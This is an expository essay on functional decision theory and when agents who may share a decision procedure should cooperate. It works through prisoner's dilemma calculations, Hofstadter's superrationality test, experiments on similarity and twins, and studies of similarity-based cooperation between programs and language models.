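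The theories give different advice when the agents' choices match for some reason other than a shared procedure. The essay *A Case for Cooperation*, from which the prison terms come, considers two siblings, Alice and Bob, who have similar genes, values and experiences. It treats these influences as a common cause of both choices, and the resulting correlation as a reason to cooperate. Suppose Alice thinks it 20% likely that Bob shares her procedure, and that otherwise their upbringing leads them to choose alike 80% of the time. Then m is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 84%. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, Alice expects $2.52 from cooperating and $1.64 from defecting if she follows EDT, so she cooperates. If she follows FDT, she counts only the 20% chance of a shared procedure, because a different output of her procedure would not have changed Bob's upbringing. She defects, since 20% is below the threshold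 whatever c is.

The essay also notes that the siblings' choices may be independent once the common cause is known. If Alice knew exactly how their upbringing had inclined them both, only the 20% would remain, and she would defect under EDT too. Their parents would have raised q if they taught both children to reason about such problems in the same way, but may have raised only m if they gave both a dislike of betrayal.

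### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argued for cooperation by assuming, in effect, that q is 1 among rational players. He argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do, everyone who reasons correctly reaches the same answer, just as children in distant counties all find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Rational players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and each is better off if all cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on.

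He illustrates why a player cannot hope to outwit someone who thinks the same way. A music lover wants to go to Concert A, and hopes her friend Jane will go to Concert B on the same evening and tell her about it. She values Jane's opinion because they have the same taste, but this means that Jane will go to Concert A too. A player who hopes to defect while a like-minded player cooperates makes the same mistake.

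Others have since made the idea precise. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017), superrational players of a symmetric game consider only the outcomes in which they both use the same strategy, and pick the best. Fourny extends this to asymmetric games. The players repeatedly rule out any outcome that gives one of them less than she could guarantee herself, until at most one remains. In some games none remains, but if one does, no other outcome is better for both players. *Superrational types* (2018) adds types, which describe what each player knows and believes, and uses an equivalence relation to extend superrationality to players whose types come from different sets.

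Fourny's players predict each other perfectly, so someone who is only 40% sure of the resemblance can't use his method to decide what to do. She can use FDT, because q can take any value. FDT also doesn't require rational people to reason alike, and Hofstadter's own test suggests that they may not.

### Hofstadter's test

In 1983, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once between cooperating and defecting. *Scientific American* paid them as if each had played the other nineteen, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0 per game. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95. He told them not to consult anyone and to aim only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

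He hoped they would all cooperate and expected most to do so, but 14 defected and 6 cooperated, so the defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Two players picked at random from the twenty would have made the same choice 56% of the time, well below the 71% that an EDT agent needs to cooperate.

The players' reasons are more informative about q than the totals are. The physicist Sidney Nagel defected because he thought his choice would not affect anyone else's. Of the cooperators, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to name him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Hofstadter complained that the cooperators had cooperated for the wrong reasons. An FDT agent who knew the players' reasons would have defected, because hardly any of them would have chosen differently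 if her procedure had given a different output.

Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that everyone else went through the same thoughts as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and correctly predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that against so many cooperators he would get about three times as much by defecting, so he defected. Hofstadter objected that the others could make the same calculation. If they had thought exactly as Buresh did, they would all have defected too, and his prediction would have been wrong. It was right because they resembled him in their mixture of inclinations but not in the reasoning that led to his choice, so he had, in effect, a good estimate of c, and q was low.

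The test was small, and the letter's wording may have encouraged defection. It said that defectors always do better than cooperators, and that each player would hope to be the only defector. Hofstadter later wished he had stressed that all the players were rational. He also left them to guess how alike they were, whereas later experimenters have told players this directly.

### What the agent's own reasoning tells her

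Readers discussed the test again in the comments on gwern's LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012), which introduces the essays. One commenter, orthonormal, would have asked how many of the players were thinking about the symmetry between them. A player who thinks about it is in effect choosing for everyone who reasons that way, and should treat everyone else's choices as fixed.

The q rule gives the size this group must be, with q as the share of her nineteen opponents who reason as she does. If 30% of the rest cooperate, as in Hofstadter's result, the threshold is 1.3/3.3, or about 39%, so she should cooperate if at least 8 of the 19 reason as she does. With 8, she expects $33.90 from cooperating and $32.20 from defecting. With 7, the figures are $31.80 and $33.40. In orthonormal's view, nobody in Hofstadter's group had reasoned this way. If so, defecting would have been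 correct in 1983, though cooperating might be correct among experienced LessWrong users.

Caspar Oesterheld replied that the opposite might be true. Someone in 1983 who had never heard of such problems and thought of the argument herself would have had only one example of how people reason about them, her own. Her thinking of it would have been strong evidence that others would too. A player today may have read surveys of how people choose in these problems, so her own reasoning is weaker evidence about the others.

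An FDT agent can partly accept Oesterheld's point. If the argument from symmetry occurs to her, she may raise her estimate of q, just as she would if she overheard another player making it. But she must do this before comparing the outputs, because q has to be the same for both. She should lower her estimate if she starts to rely on a subtle consideration that few people would notice, because the other player's choice is then less likely to depend on the same procedure.

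Hofstadter describes a case, devised by his friend the logician Bob Wolf, in which a player's own thoughts make her lose confidence in everyone else. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Although it seems obvious that everyone should refrain, a player may hesitate slightly because she worries that one of the others will hesitate. She then realises that everyone else is probably hesitating too, which worries her much more, and soon she is sure that someone will push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and thinks that clever players may be more prone to it than slow ones.

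FDT prevents part of this slide. If the agent's procedure outputs "refrain", the other players who run it will refrain too, so her hesitation gives her no reason to fear that they will push, unless they might make errors in carrying it out. She has to worry only about players with other procedures. Refraining is better if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%, so each must be at least 88.6% likely to refrain if their choices are otherwise independent. If players with other procedures push half the time, q must be above about 77%. With one other player instead of nineteen, she should refrain even if q were zero, because a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth more than $100.

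### When matching is costly

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared procedure helps the players because they can both cooperate. In other games, the best outcome requires them to act differently from each other. The philosopher Reed Richter devised one such game in the 1980s, and Schwarz discusses it in *Ah, sh, push it!*. Two people in separate rooms each have a button to push or leave alone. The table shows what each receives.

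| | Other pushes | Other does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pushes | €10 | €100 |
| Agent does not push | €100 | −€1,000 |

Suppose the other player is an exact duplicate and the world is deterministic. The two cannot act differently, so FDT and EDT agents push and receive €10 rather than lose €1,000. CDT gives no stable advice. If a CDT agent is confident that her duplicate will push, she expects to do better by not pushing, but once she decides not to push, she has reason to think her duplicate won't either. She expects to do equally well either way only when she thinks her duplicate is about 92.4% likely to push.

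In the discussion below Schwarz's post, Richter argued that someone who had played this game with her duplicate a thousand times could be confident that both would push again, and that anyone who thinks it crazy not to push must give up simple CDT. Schwarz answered that CDT can survive if an agent cannot rationally be both confident and reflective about what she will do. But he admitted that there is something bad about a theory under which it makes no difference, at the moment of choice, whether she pushes.

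Now suppose that the other player runs the agent's procedure with probability q, and otherwise is certain to push. Pushing is then worth €10 either way. Not pushing is worth

q × −1,000 + (1 − q) × 100 = 100 − 1,100q

Not pushing is therefore better only if q is below 90/1,100, or about 8%. On average, not pushing gains €45 if q is 5% and loses €10 if q is 10%. The threshold is low because a shared decision not to push is so costly. If unrelated players push less than 92.4% of the time, pushing is better whatever q is.

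Schwarz also considers a partner who may not be a duplicate but whom the agent knows to be ideally rational. If pushing is the only rational act, she can be certain that her partner will push, and then she would get more by not pushing. He presents this as a problem for both CDT and EDT. An FDT agent avoids the problem if rational agents share a procedure, because when she supposes that her procedure outputs "don't push", she must suppose that her partner's does too. If rational agents can use different procedures, she has to estimate q again.

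Duplicates can do better still if each has an independent source of randomness. If their shared procedure has each of them push with probability 92.4%, they sometimes act differently, and each receives €16.81 on average instead of €10. Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma shows the advantage of randomising more clearly. A trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars, to be paid to whoever sends a telegram if nobody else does. If they all follow the same deterministic rule, nobody wins. Superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one chosen number comes up. Exactly one of them replies about 38% of the time, so each has almost a 2% chance of winning. Players must also stay silent when the number doesn't come up, because otherwise their choice doesn't depend on the die.

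### Uncertainty about q itself

An agent may be unsure of q, the probability that another player shares her procedure. For a single choice, only her expected value of q matters, because each output's expected payoff is linear in q. Suppose the payoffs are $5, $3, $1 and $0, c is one half, and q is equally likely to be 0 or 80%. She should treat q as 40% and defect, because cooperating is better only above 43%. This shortcut assumes that c is the same at each value of q. If players who are less likely to share her procedure are also more generous, she has to calculate the expected payoffs at each value of q and then average them.

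The spread of values matters if she can find out more before choosing. If she defects without learning anything, her expected payoff is $2.20. If she first learns which value of q is correct, she defects and expects $3 when it is 0, and cooperates and expects $2.70 when it is 80%. Her average is then $2.85, so the information is worth up to 65 cents to her. If she had been sure from the start that q was 40%, being told so would have been worth nothing.

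Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an FDT agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. Here she must still consider whether the other player learns it too. The figure of 65 cents is based on the assumption that if he runs her procedure, he receives the same message. If only she receives it, their inputs differ, and her output on reading "80%" may not determine what he does.

An agent may also be unable to settle on an average value for q. She might know only that q is between 10% and 70%, with no reason to favour any figure in that range. She can still decide if the whole range is on one side of the threshold, as it would be in the twin dilemma. But with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, the threshold is inside the range, and the FDT formula does not determine what she should do.

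She could judge each act by its lowest expected payoff in the range, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. If c is one half, the lowest expected payoff is $1.65 for cooperating, when q is 10%, and $1.60 for defecting, when q is 70%, so she cooperates. Yet defecting is better at the middle of the range, 40%. The rule also fits awkwardly with FDT, because she assumes a low q when judging cooperation and a high q when judging defection, although her choice does not affect q. She could instead compare the acts at the same q each time. The expected payoff from cooperating is then up to $1.15 lower than from defecting, and the expected payoff from defecting is up to $0.95 lower than from cooperating, so she defects if she wants to minimize the most she could regret her choice.

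Bauch and Hartmann (2025), in *Dependence uncertainty*, study a related problem, in which a decision maker knows the probability of each of two uncertain facts but not how the facts are connected. In one of their examples, a government thinks it two-thirds likely that the opposition supports a reform and one-quarter likely that public protest will be weak. The probability that both are true could be anywhere from zero to one quarter. The decision maker may judge each option by its worst case, or assign probabilities to the possible connections and give extra weight to bad results.

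Their model does not directly cover the link between an agent's choice and another player's, because the probabilities in it do not vary with what the decision maker does. But it can apply to an FDT agent if the two facts are whether the other player shares her procedure and whether he has a generous temperament, which decides his choice only if he does not share it. Suppose that the first has a probability of 40% and the second 50%, and that she has no idea how they are connected. The probability that he is generous and does not share her procedure, which can be called x, is then anywhere from 10% to 50%. With the same payoffs, her outputs are worth:

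Cooperate: 1.2 + 3x dollars

Defect: 1 + 4x dollars

If temperament and procedure are independent, x is 30%, and she expects $2.10 from cooperating and $2.20 from defecting. In the worst case for both acts, x is 10%, and she expects $1.50 from cooperating and $1.40 from defecting. She judges by the worst case, so she cooperates, while an agent who assumed that temperament and procedure were independent would defect. Bauch and Hartmann use the term "dependence premium" for the amount that someone would pay to remove the dependence between the facts. For her, it is 60 cents for cooperating and 80 cents for defecting. Defecting loses more because it pays best against generous strangers, and she cannot rule out that there are few of them.

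## Players who are told how similar they are

Hofstadter left his players to guess how much they had in common. Other researchers have measured players' similarity or given them information about it before the game. Most find that people cooperate more with someone who seems like themselves. An FDT agent would do the same if the similarity raised her estimate of q. But people may also cooperate with similar partners because they like them. And even a CDT agent has a reason to stay similar if becoming different would cause her partner to detect the difference and defect.

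### A threshold for perceived similarity

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed in 2009 that a player in a prisoner's dilemma estimates how likely the other is to make the same choice, and cooperates if that probability is high enough. He calls the theory subjective expected relative similarity (SERS). *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) uses the same threshold for the match probability m as an EDT agent does, so SERS is in effect EDT with a subjective estimate of m. Like EDT, it ignores why the players match.

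Fischer and Savranevski tested the theory on 504 students. In pairs, the students sat side by side, looked at twelve sequences of symbols, and guessed whether each came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses. They saw each other's guesses for the last six sequences. They then went to separate cubicles and played a game once, for money. After choosing, but before hearing the result, each rated how closely the other's thinking resembled their own.

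Some pairs played one of two prisoner's dilemmas. In both, T was 20, R was 16 and S was 1, but P was 4 in the first and 12 in the second, which raised the threshold from 61% to 83%. Cooperation fell from 73.6% to 43.5%. SERS predicts this drop, but other motives would also produce it. Cooperating against a defector costs a player 3 in the first game and 11 in the second, so anyone who fears exploitation will be more cautious in the second. Concern for the partner has a similar effect. A player who valued her partner's money as much as her own would cooperate in the first game whatever he did. In the second, she would cooperate only if she thought he was fairly likely to do so, because two defectors receive 24 in total, while a cooperator and a defector receive only 21.

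The similarity ratings are more directly relevant to the theory. Fischer and Savranevski also used chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and a version of the battle of the sexes in which the players do best by choosing differently. The table shows how often players in each game cooperated, or chose the option that SERS recommends when players are similar.

| Game | Rated the other less similar | Rated the other more similar |
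|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Chicken | 51.1% | 77.5% |
| Battle of the sexes | 44.8% | 62.0% |

The experimenters did not manipulate these ratings, which the players gave after choosing. Someone who has just cooperated may prefer to think that her partner reasons as she does, in which case her choice explains her rating. The number of matching guesses would be a better measure, because the players made their guesses before the game. It correlated only 0.37 with the ratings, so the players' sense of similarity also came from something else.

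### Prediction or liking

In *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination*, Chierchia and Coricelli (2015) told 68 participants whether they and a counterpart had responded in the same way to three words describing a person. The participants then chose between a small, safe payment and a larger one that depended on the counterpart's choice. Similarity made them take the risk more often when the larger payment required both players to take it, and less often when the payment required the two to choose differently.

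Players seem to have used similarity to predict the counterpart's choice, since they became bolder in one game and more cautious in the other. Greater trust alone should not have caused both changes. Liking the other person could still produce this pattern, because a player who avoids the risk in the second game leaves them the larger payment.

A University of Delaware thesis, *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, tried to separate similarity from trust with photographs. Separate groups rated 125 faces for trustworthiness and for similarity to themselves. New participants then said how likely they would be to cooperate with the person pictured, in 54 dilemmas with varying payoffs. They were more willing to cooperate with similar partners, even after the analysis controlled for trustworthiness. But a face reveals almost nothing about how someone reasons about a prisoner's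 dilemma, so an FDT agent who saw only the photograph should barely change her estimate of q.

The thesis also found no sign that the effect of similarity depended on the payoffs. Under SERS, raising the match probability from 60% to 70% should change a player's choice if the payoffs set the threshold at 65%, but not if they set it at 90%. Participants may have treated similarity and good payoffs as two separate reasons to cooperate. The result is only weak evidence against SERS, because the switch at the threshold becomes gradual if people's estimates vary a lot, which makes such a difference hard to detect.

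Another way to find out why people cooperate is to give them Newcomb's problem as well. Someone who cooperates because her choice is evidence about her partner's should also take one box. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that compared people's choices in the two problems. Tversky and Shafir found a strong correlation in 1992, Toplak and Stanovich found none in 2002, and Goldberg and colleagues reported both results in one paper in 2005. Even a consistent correlation would not show whether people think like EDT agents or like FDT agents, since both take one box.

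### Identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to human copies. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma with their twins. The identical pairs cooperated more often and kept cooperating for longer once they had started. But the game had many rounds, so a twin who defected could expect retaliation in the next, and the two would still be siblings after the game. Either twin could therefore have cooperated without thinking that the other's choice depended on their own decision procedure.

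It may not require much strategy either, because identical twins tend to be fonder of each other than fraternal twins are. *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017) describes a survey of twins who grew up in different homes and met later. About 80% of the identical twins felt closer to their twin than to a best friend, or found the twin more familiar, compared with about 60% of the fraternal twins. Far fewer felt this way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. Segal thinks identical twins are drawn to each other because they notice how alike they are. If so, an experimenter who makes two people seem more alike may also make them fonder of each other.

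Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, asked 1,443 twins to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they would sacrifice their life to save their twin's. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44. Identical twins whose families had mistaken them for fraternal still averaged 7.86, so the difference does not seem to come from the twins' beliefs about their genes. It also cannot come from reasoning about a shared procedure, because the question involves no choice by the other twin.

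Twins also resemble each other in tasks that don't involve affection. McGuire, Marelich and colleagues (2014), in *Meeting of minds*, had 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs answer a questionnaire twice, once as individuals and once while trying to match their twin without communicating. Identical twins matched more often than fraternal twins, and both kinds matched more often when they were trying to. An earlier study of children, *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, also included pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age, and again identical twins agreed most.

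Resemblance doesn't always help people cooperate. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, twins aged 7 to 9 pulled marbles out of an apparatus together. When they had to take turns winning marbles, fraternal twins competed more than identical twins. When every success rewarded both children, identical twins competed much more, because they fought over which end of the apparatus to use. Perhaps both twins preferred the same end.

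Letting only one twin choose would help separate affection from reasoning about similarity. Suppose she can keep $1 or give her twin $3. A fond twin may give the $3. An FDT agent who cares only about her own winnings keeps the $1, because her twin has no choice that could repay her. The experimenter should not pick the chooser at random, because an updateless agent would then also count the case in which her twin was picked, and would give. Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar one-sided choice to explain how their theory differs from the "green beard" effect in biology, where a gene makes its carriers help others they can recognize as carriers. Such a gene spreads even if the recipient has nothing to decide.

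### What the twins' choices say about q

Even identical twins' choices are only weakly correlated in the trust game, where one player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. The review *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* gives results from two twin studies by Cesarini and colleagues. Among identical twins, the correlation in how much they sent was 0.13 in the United States and 0.25 in Sweden, and the correlation in how much they returned was 0.26 in the United States and 0.29 in Sweden. The correlations for fraternal twins were lower, between 0.01 and 0.18.

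A simple model, not used in these studies, relates such figures to q. Suppose that with probability q two twins share a procedure and choose exactly alike, and that otherwise they choose independently, with the same spread of choices. The correlation between their choices then equals q. If the model were right, q would be between 13% and 29% for identical twins in these games. When the payoffs are $5, $3, $1 and $0, that is too low for an FDT agent to cooperate, because q must be at least a third. It is more than enough with the prizes in the twin dilemma.

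The model may be wrong in either direction, so the correlation sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on q. Twins who share a procedure could still choose differently because one was tired or misread the instructions, and twins with no procedure in common could choose alike because both inherited a generous temperament. An experimenter could learn more by varying the payoffs and checking whether both twins switch choices at the same payoffs. Twins who worked through the problem in the same way should switch together, while two generous twins might agree on average but switch at different payoffs. This test would not be conclusive, because matching temperaments might also produce matching switches.

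Most people in these studies had probably never considered whether their choice and their twin's came from the same procedure, so the averages also provide little evidence about a pair in which one twin is an FDT agent.

### Programs that can see a difference

Oesterheld and colleagues study cooperation between similar programs without assuming that the programs share a procedure. Two people, whom they call principals, each submit a program to play one prisoner's dilemma for them. Before choosing, each program receives a number that measures, with some random error, how different the two programs are. The principals are ordinary self-interested players, so they need only CDT to decide which program to submit.

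In the simplest version, each program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold. That number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus an error, which the computer draws uniformly from 0 to 1, separately for each program. Let T, R, P and S be 4, 3, 1 and 0. If both principals submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and neither program can receive a number above 1, so both cooperate and each principal gets 3.

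Suppose one principal tries to exploit the other by lowering her threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so both programs receive numbers between 0.1 and 1.1. Hers defects if the number is above 0.9, which happens 20% of the time. The other program still has a threshold of 1, but it now defects 10% of the time. With these payoffs, she gains 1 whenever her own program defects and loses 3 whenever the other one does. Her change therefore gains her 0.2 and costs her 0.3, leaving her with 2.9 on average. Lower thresholds do worse still:

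| Her threshold | Her program cooperates | The other cooperates | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Raising her threshold above 1 does not help either, because it widens the gap and makes the other program defect while hers keeps cooperating. Neither principal can gain by changing her threshold alone, so the pair of thresholds is a Nash equilibrium.

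When she lowers her threshold, her program's cooperation falls twice as fast as the other player's, because the change makes her program stricter and also widens the gap. The punishment therefore deters her only if the other player's cooperation is worth at least twice what she gains by defecting. Here it is worth three times as much. If it were worth only 1.5 times as much, she would gain 0.2 and lose 0.15 by lowering her threshold to 0.9, so this would no longer be an equilibrium.

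Cooperation here depends on a causal chain in which a principal's choice of program changes the number, and the number changes what the other program does. It also requires that she can't change her mind. If a CDT agent could see the number and then choose freely, she would defect, because the other program's number would already be fixed. In the twin dilemma, by contrast, neither twin observes the other, so only their shared procedure gives them a reason to cooperate.

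The two mechanisms can also lead to different results for the same pair. If both principals submit a threshold of 0, their programs are identical, yet both defect. This is also an equilibrium, because a principal gains nothing by changing her program alone. Similarity therefore doesn't lead players out of mutual defection, although it makes cooperation stable in this game. Two FDT principals who knew that they shared a procedure would both submit 1, because they would compare what happens when both thresholds change together.

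If the errors in the number double in size, the principals can double their thresholds and get the same payoffs. But if the errors have no upper limit, two programs that respond to the number cannot always cooperate, since even exact copies will sometimes seem very different. For example, suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the other player's cooperation is worth exactly twice what a player gains by defecting. Then the programs cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium.

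Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, with one program always cooperating and the other only two-thirds of the time. In symmetric games like this one, however, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats them alike, a copy never counts as more different than another program, and one further condition holds.

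The measure must reflect how the programs choose. If the programs received only each other's labels, such as numbers from 1 to 100 that their principals picked freely, a defector could copy a cooperator's label, and every equilibrium would be mutual defection. The words and faces in the experiments on people are closer to labels. Someone who shares a partner's three words can defect without changing them, and in a game played once, the partner finds out too late to respond. Fear of being seen to differ therefore cannot explain cooperation in those experiments, although it may explain some of the cooperation between twins who play many rounds.

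### Whether programs learn to cooperate

An equilibrium is of little use if the players never find it, so Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each network can cooperate to any degree and must learn what counts as cooperating. Mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns adjusting, each improving its own payoff while the other stayed fixed.

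Networks that started from random settings ended in mutual defection or close to it in all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. At the start, neither network responds to similarity, so neither gains by cooperating.

In another 28 runs, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Each network learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to move towards defection as the difference grew. The two networks then trained against each other as before. They ended in partial cooperation in 26 of the 28 runs, and the average payoff over all the runs was −2.77. To check for equilibrium, the experimenters made 10,000 random changes to each network. In 25 of the 26 partially cooperative runs, none of these changes improved the changed network's payoff.

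In the first stage, when the networks train separately, any change to a network also changes its copy, so the training method compares outcomes as an FDT agent would in the twin dilemma. In the second stage, one network changes while the other stays fixed, and cooperation survives only because the fixed network responds to the growing difference between them. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but soon lost part of that cooperation in the second.

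Oesterheld and colleagues also tried LOLA, a method in which each network takes into account how its behaviour affects what the other learns. LOLA sometimes produced cooperation without the separate training, but this depended heavily on the random starting point. Even with each of the six most promising settings, only between 1 and 12 of 20 further runs ended in partial cooperation.

What a program learns to do against an exact copy of itself also depends on its learning method. Oesterheld and colleagues cite work by Bell and colleagues in which Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each act from past rewards, leads a program to defect against its copy. Other learning methods lead to cooperation. Even a program facing an exact copy will act on the dependence between their choices only if its way of choosing takes that dependence into account.

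### Language models and their copies

Two instances of one language model are also nearly exact copies, apart from the randomness in how they pick words. Researchers can run them thousands of times, but cooperation between them can have several causes. In the prisoner's dilemma used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), each model learns from its instructions that it will play ten rounds with the same player. Defecting in the first round could bring nine rounds of retaliation, so a model might cooperate without any belief about whether the other player shares its procedure.

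To isolate the effect of this belief, an experiment would use a single round, so that the threat of retaliation could not explain cooperation. The researchers would tell some models that the other player was a copy and others that it was an unrelated program, and would separately vary whether this was true. If models cooperated more when told that they faced a copy, they might still be imitating text in which people treat copies of themselves kindly. To check for this, the researchers could use the one-sided choice between keeping $1 and giving $3, in which the recipient decides nothing. If models were also more generous there when told that the recipient was a copy, kindness would be a more likely explanation than reasoning about a shared procedure.

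## Two agents who approximate the same theory in different ways

Two agents may both try to follow FDT and still run different procedures. Neither can carry out the theory exactly, because calculating the expected utility of every possible output would take more time and memory than any real agent has, so each takes shortcuts. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin (2022) argues that if their shortcuts differ, under FDT each should defect against the other. His argument applies to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, where the agent intervenes on the output of its own procedure. He prefers a version in which the agent conditions on that output, treating it as evidence about the other player.

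### Why the intervention reaches only one agent

Kollin pictures a decision theory as a table that lists an act for every situation an agent could face. In the graph for two ideal agents, one node stands for this table, and arrows run from it to both agents' acts. An agent who sets the node to "cooperate" therefore changes both acts.

The graph for real agents has an extra layer. The ideal theory is at the top, with an arrow to each agent's approximation of it, and each approximation has an arrow to that agent's act. One agent might estimate expected utilities from a random sample of outcomes, while the other relies on rules of thumb. Kollin assumes that each does what the ideal theory recommends with some probability, which depends on things like computing power, and that their errors are independent.

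If an agent sets the output of her own approximation, her act changes, but the ideal theory and the other agent's approximation don't, because no arrow leads to them from her node. The other agent's choice is then fixed, and she does better by defecting, whatever that choice is. The two choices still correlate because both depend on the ideal theory, but an FDT agent gives this correlation no more weight than one that comes from a shared upbringing.

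For example, suppose that each agent follows the ideal theory 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Before working anything out, an agent thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. The players choose alike if both follow it or both depart from it, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, her expected winnings are:

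| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on her output | $2.46 | $1.72 |
| Intervening on her output | $1.50 | $3.00 |

An agent who conditions will cooperate if both players follow the ideal theory more than about 83% of the time, or about 52% with the prizes in the twin dilemma. An agent who intervenes will defect even if both follow the theory 99% of the time.

An imperfect predictor need not cause the same difficulty. If the predictor models the agent herself, he is approximating her approximation of the ideal theory, so an arrow runs from her node to his forecast. Kollin thinks there is a good case that she would then take one box in Newcomb's problem, but is less sure what she would do if the predictor were merely a very good psychologist. An arrow could also connect two players if one copied the other's conclusions with occasional mistakes. But two players who have each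 studied the ideal theory on their own are connected only through the theory.

### Conditioning on the output

The conditional version may still count as FDT. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation that Rob Bensinger posted online, Scott Garrabrant classifies decision theories by whether the agent identifies with her algorithm or with one physical object, whether she evaluates her options with counterfactuals or with conditional probabilities, and whether she updates on what she observes. Bensinger says that Yudkowsky and Soares meant to leave the question about counterfactuals open, but failed to make this clear because they thought the counterfactual version would be easier to explain. He also quotes Soares as saying that he tried to make the formula general enough to allow conditioning, although the paper did not emphasize this.

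Kollin claims only that anyone who wants an updateless theory that cooperates reliably with similar opponents should, other things equal, prefer the conditional version. He does not think there is a neutral standard by which either version is better.

In an example from a reader's comment on the exchange, the versions differ even though nobody shares any reasoning. Ten people vote on a candidate. Either they each have a 40% chance of supporting the candidate or they each have a 60% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. If one voter supports the candidate, the probability that any other voter does so is 52%. If she opposes the candidate, it is 48%. Over nine other voters, this difference adds up to 0.36 votes, so an agent who conditions treats her vote as worth 1.36 votes. An agent who intervenes treats it as worth one, because a different output of her procedure would not have made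 the candidate more popular.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that conditioning turns FDT into updateless EDT. The agent would then take one box even if the predictor checked only whether she had a certain gene, and she had never been tested for it. A defender could exclude the gene by counting only correlations with other algorithms, since a gene is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a version of the smoking lesion in which an algorithm checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. The agent's output is then evidence about another algorithm's output, so she refrains from smoking, although refraining does her no good.

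Kollin finds the smoking lesion unpersuasive because he thinks that either the tickle defence applies and the agent should smoke, or she is not really making a choice. The termite letter does not separate the two versions either, if the agent is updateless. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, so she refuses to pay whether she conditions or intervenes. The two versions still differ only when some trait influences her whole policy without her knowledge.

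Conditioning also supports cooperation only while the agent remains unsure what the ideal theory recommends. Suppose the agent in the example above learns that it recommends cooperating. She now expects the other player to cooperate 90% of the time whatever she does, so cooperating is worth $2.70 and defecting $4.60. An updateless agent can avoid this by judging her options as she would have before she worked out the recommendation. In the exchange, Demski proposes asking how strongly two people's choices would correlate if the agent forgot some of what she knows, and says that forgetting usually increases the correlation a lot. But he regards how much to forget as a basic problem for updateless theories.

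### Attempts to restore the link

Agents who make mistakes on hard problems may make none on easy ones. Kollin considers Oesterheld's suggestion that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in one part of the table and approximate it elsewhere. If the twin dilemma is in the exact part, a single node for that part has arrows to both acts, and an agent who intervenes on it can bring about mutual cooperation. Kollin replies that the two agents' exact parts would have to cover the same situations. An agent with more computing power would probably follow the theory exactly in more situations, and even one extra entry would make her node represent a different table. Each agent would also need to be confident that the other had divided the table the same way.

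It is hard to see why an extra entry should matter. Suppose both agents are exact in the twin dilemma, and one is also exact in a complicated auction. Their choices in the dilemma depend on the entry for the dilemma, which both obtain from the ideal theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula likewise intervenes on the procedure's output for one set of inputs, not on a whole table. Kollin considers dividing the table into single situations but doubts that agents could always do so, because situations may vary continuously and agents may be unable to describe them in full.

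His other answer is more convincing. He thinks most agents will almost never apply the theory exactly in the situations that matter. A dilemma with two options and four known prizes is easy, but two companies deciding whether to start a price war must first estimate their costs, their customers' reactions and each other's plans. They are unlikely to do all this in the same way.

Perhaps both agents would choose the same obvious way to approximate the theory, just as two people who have lost each other in a city both go to the main station. Kollin thinks this is plausible, but argues that it helps the conditional version more. An agent who conditions benefits from any increase in similarity, while an agent who intervenes needs the two approximations to be identical. If one agent had more computing power, she would also have to leave some of it unused to match the other, and so would follow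 the ideal theory less accurately.

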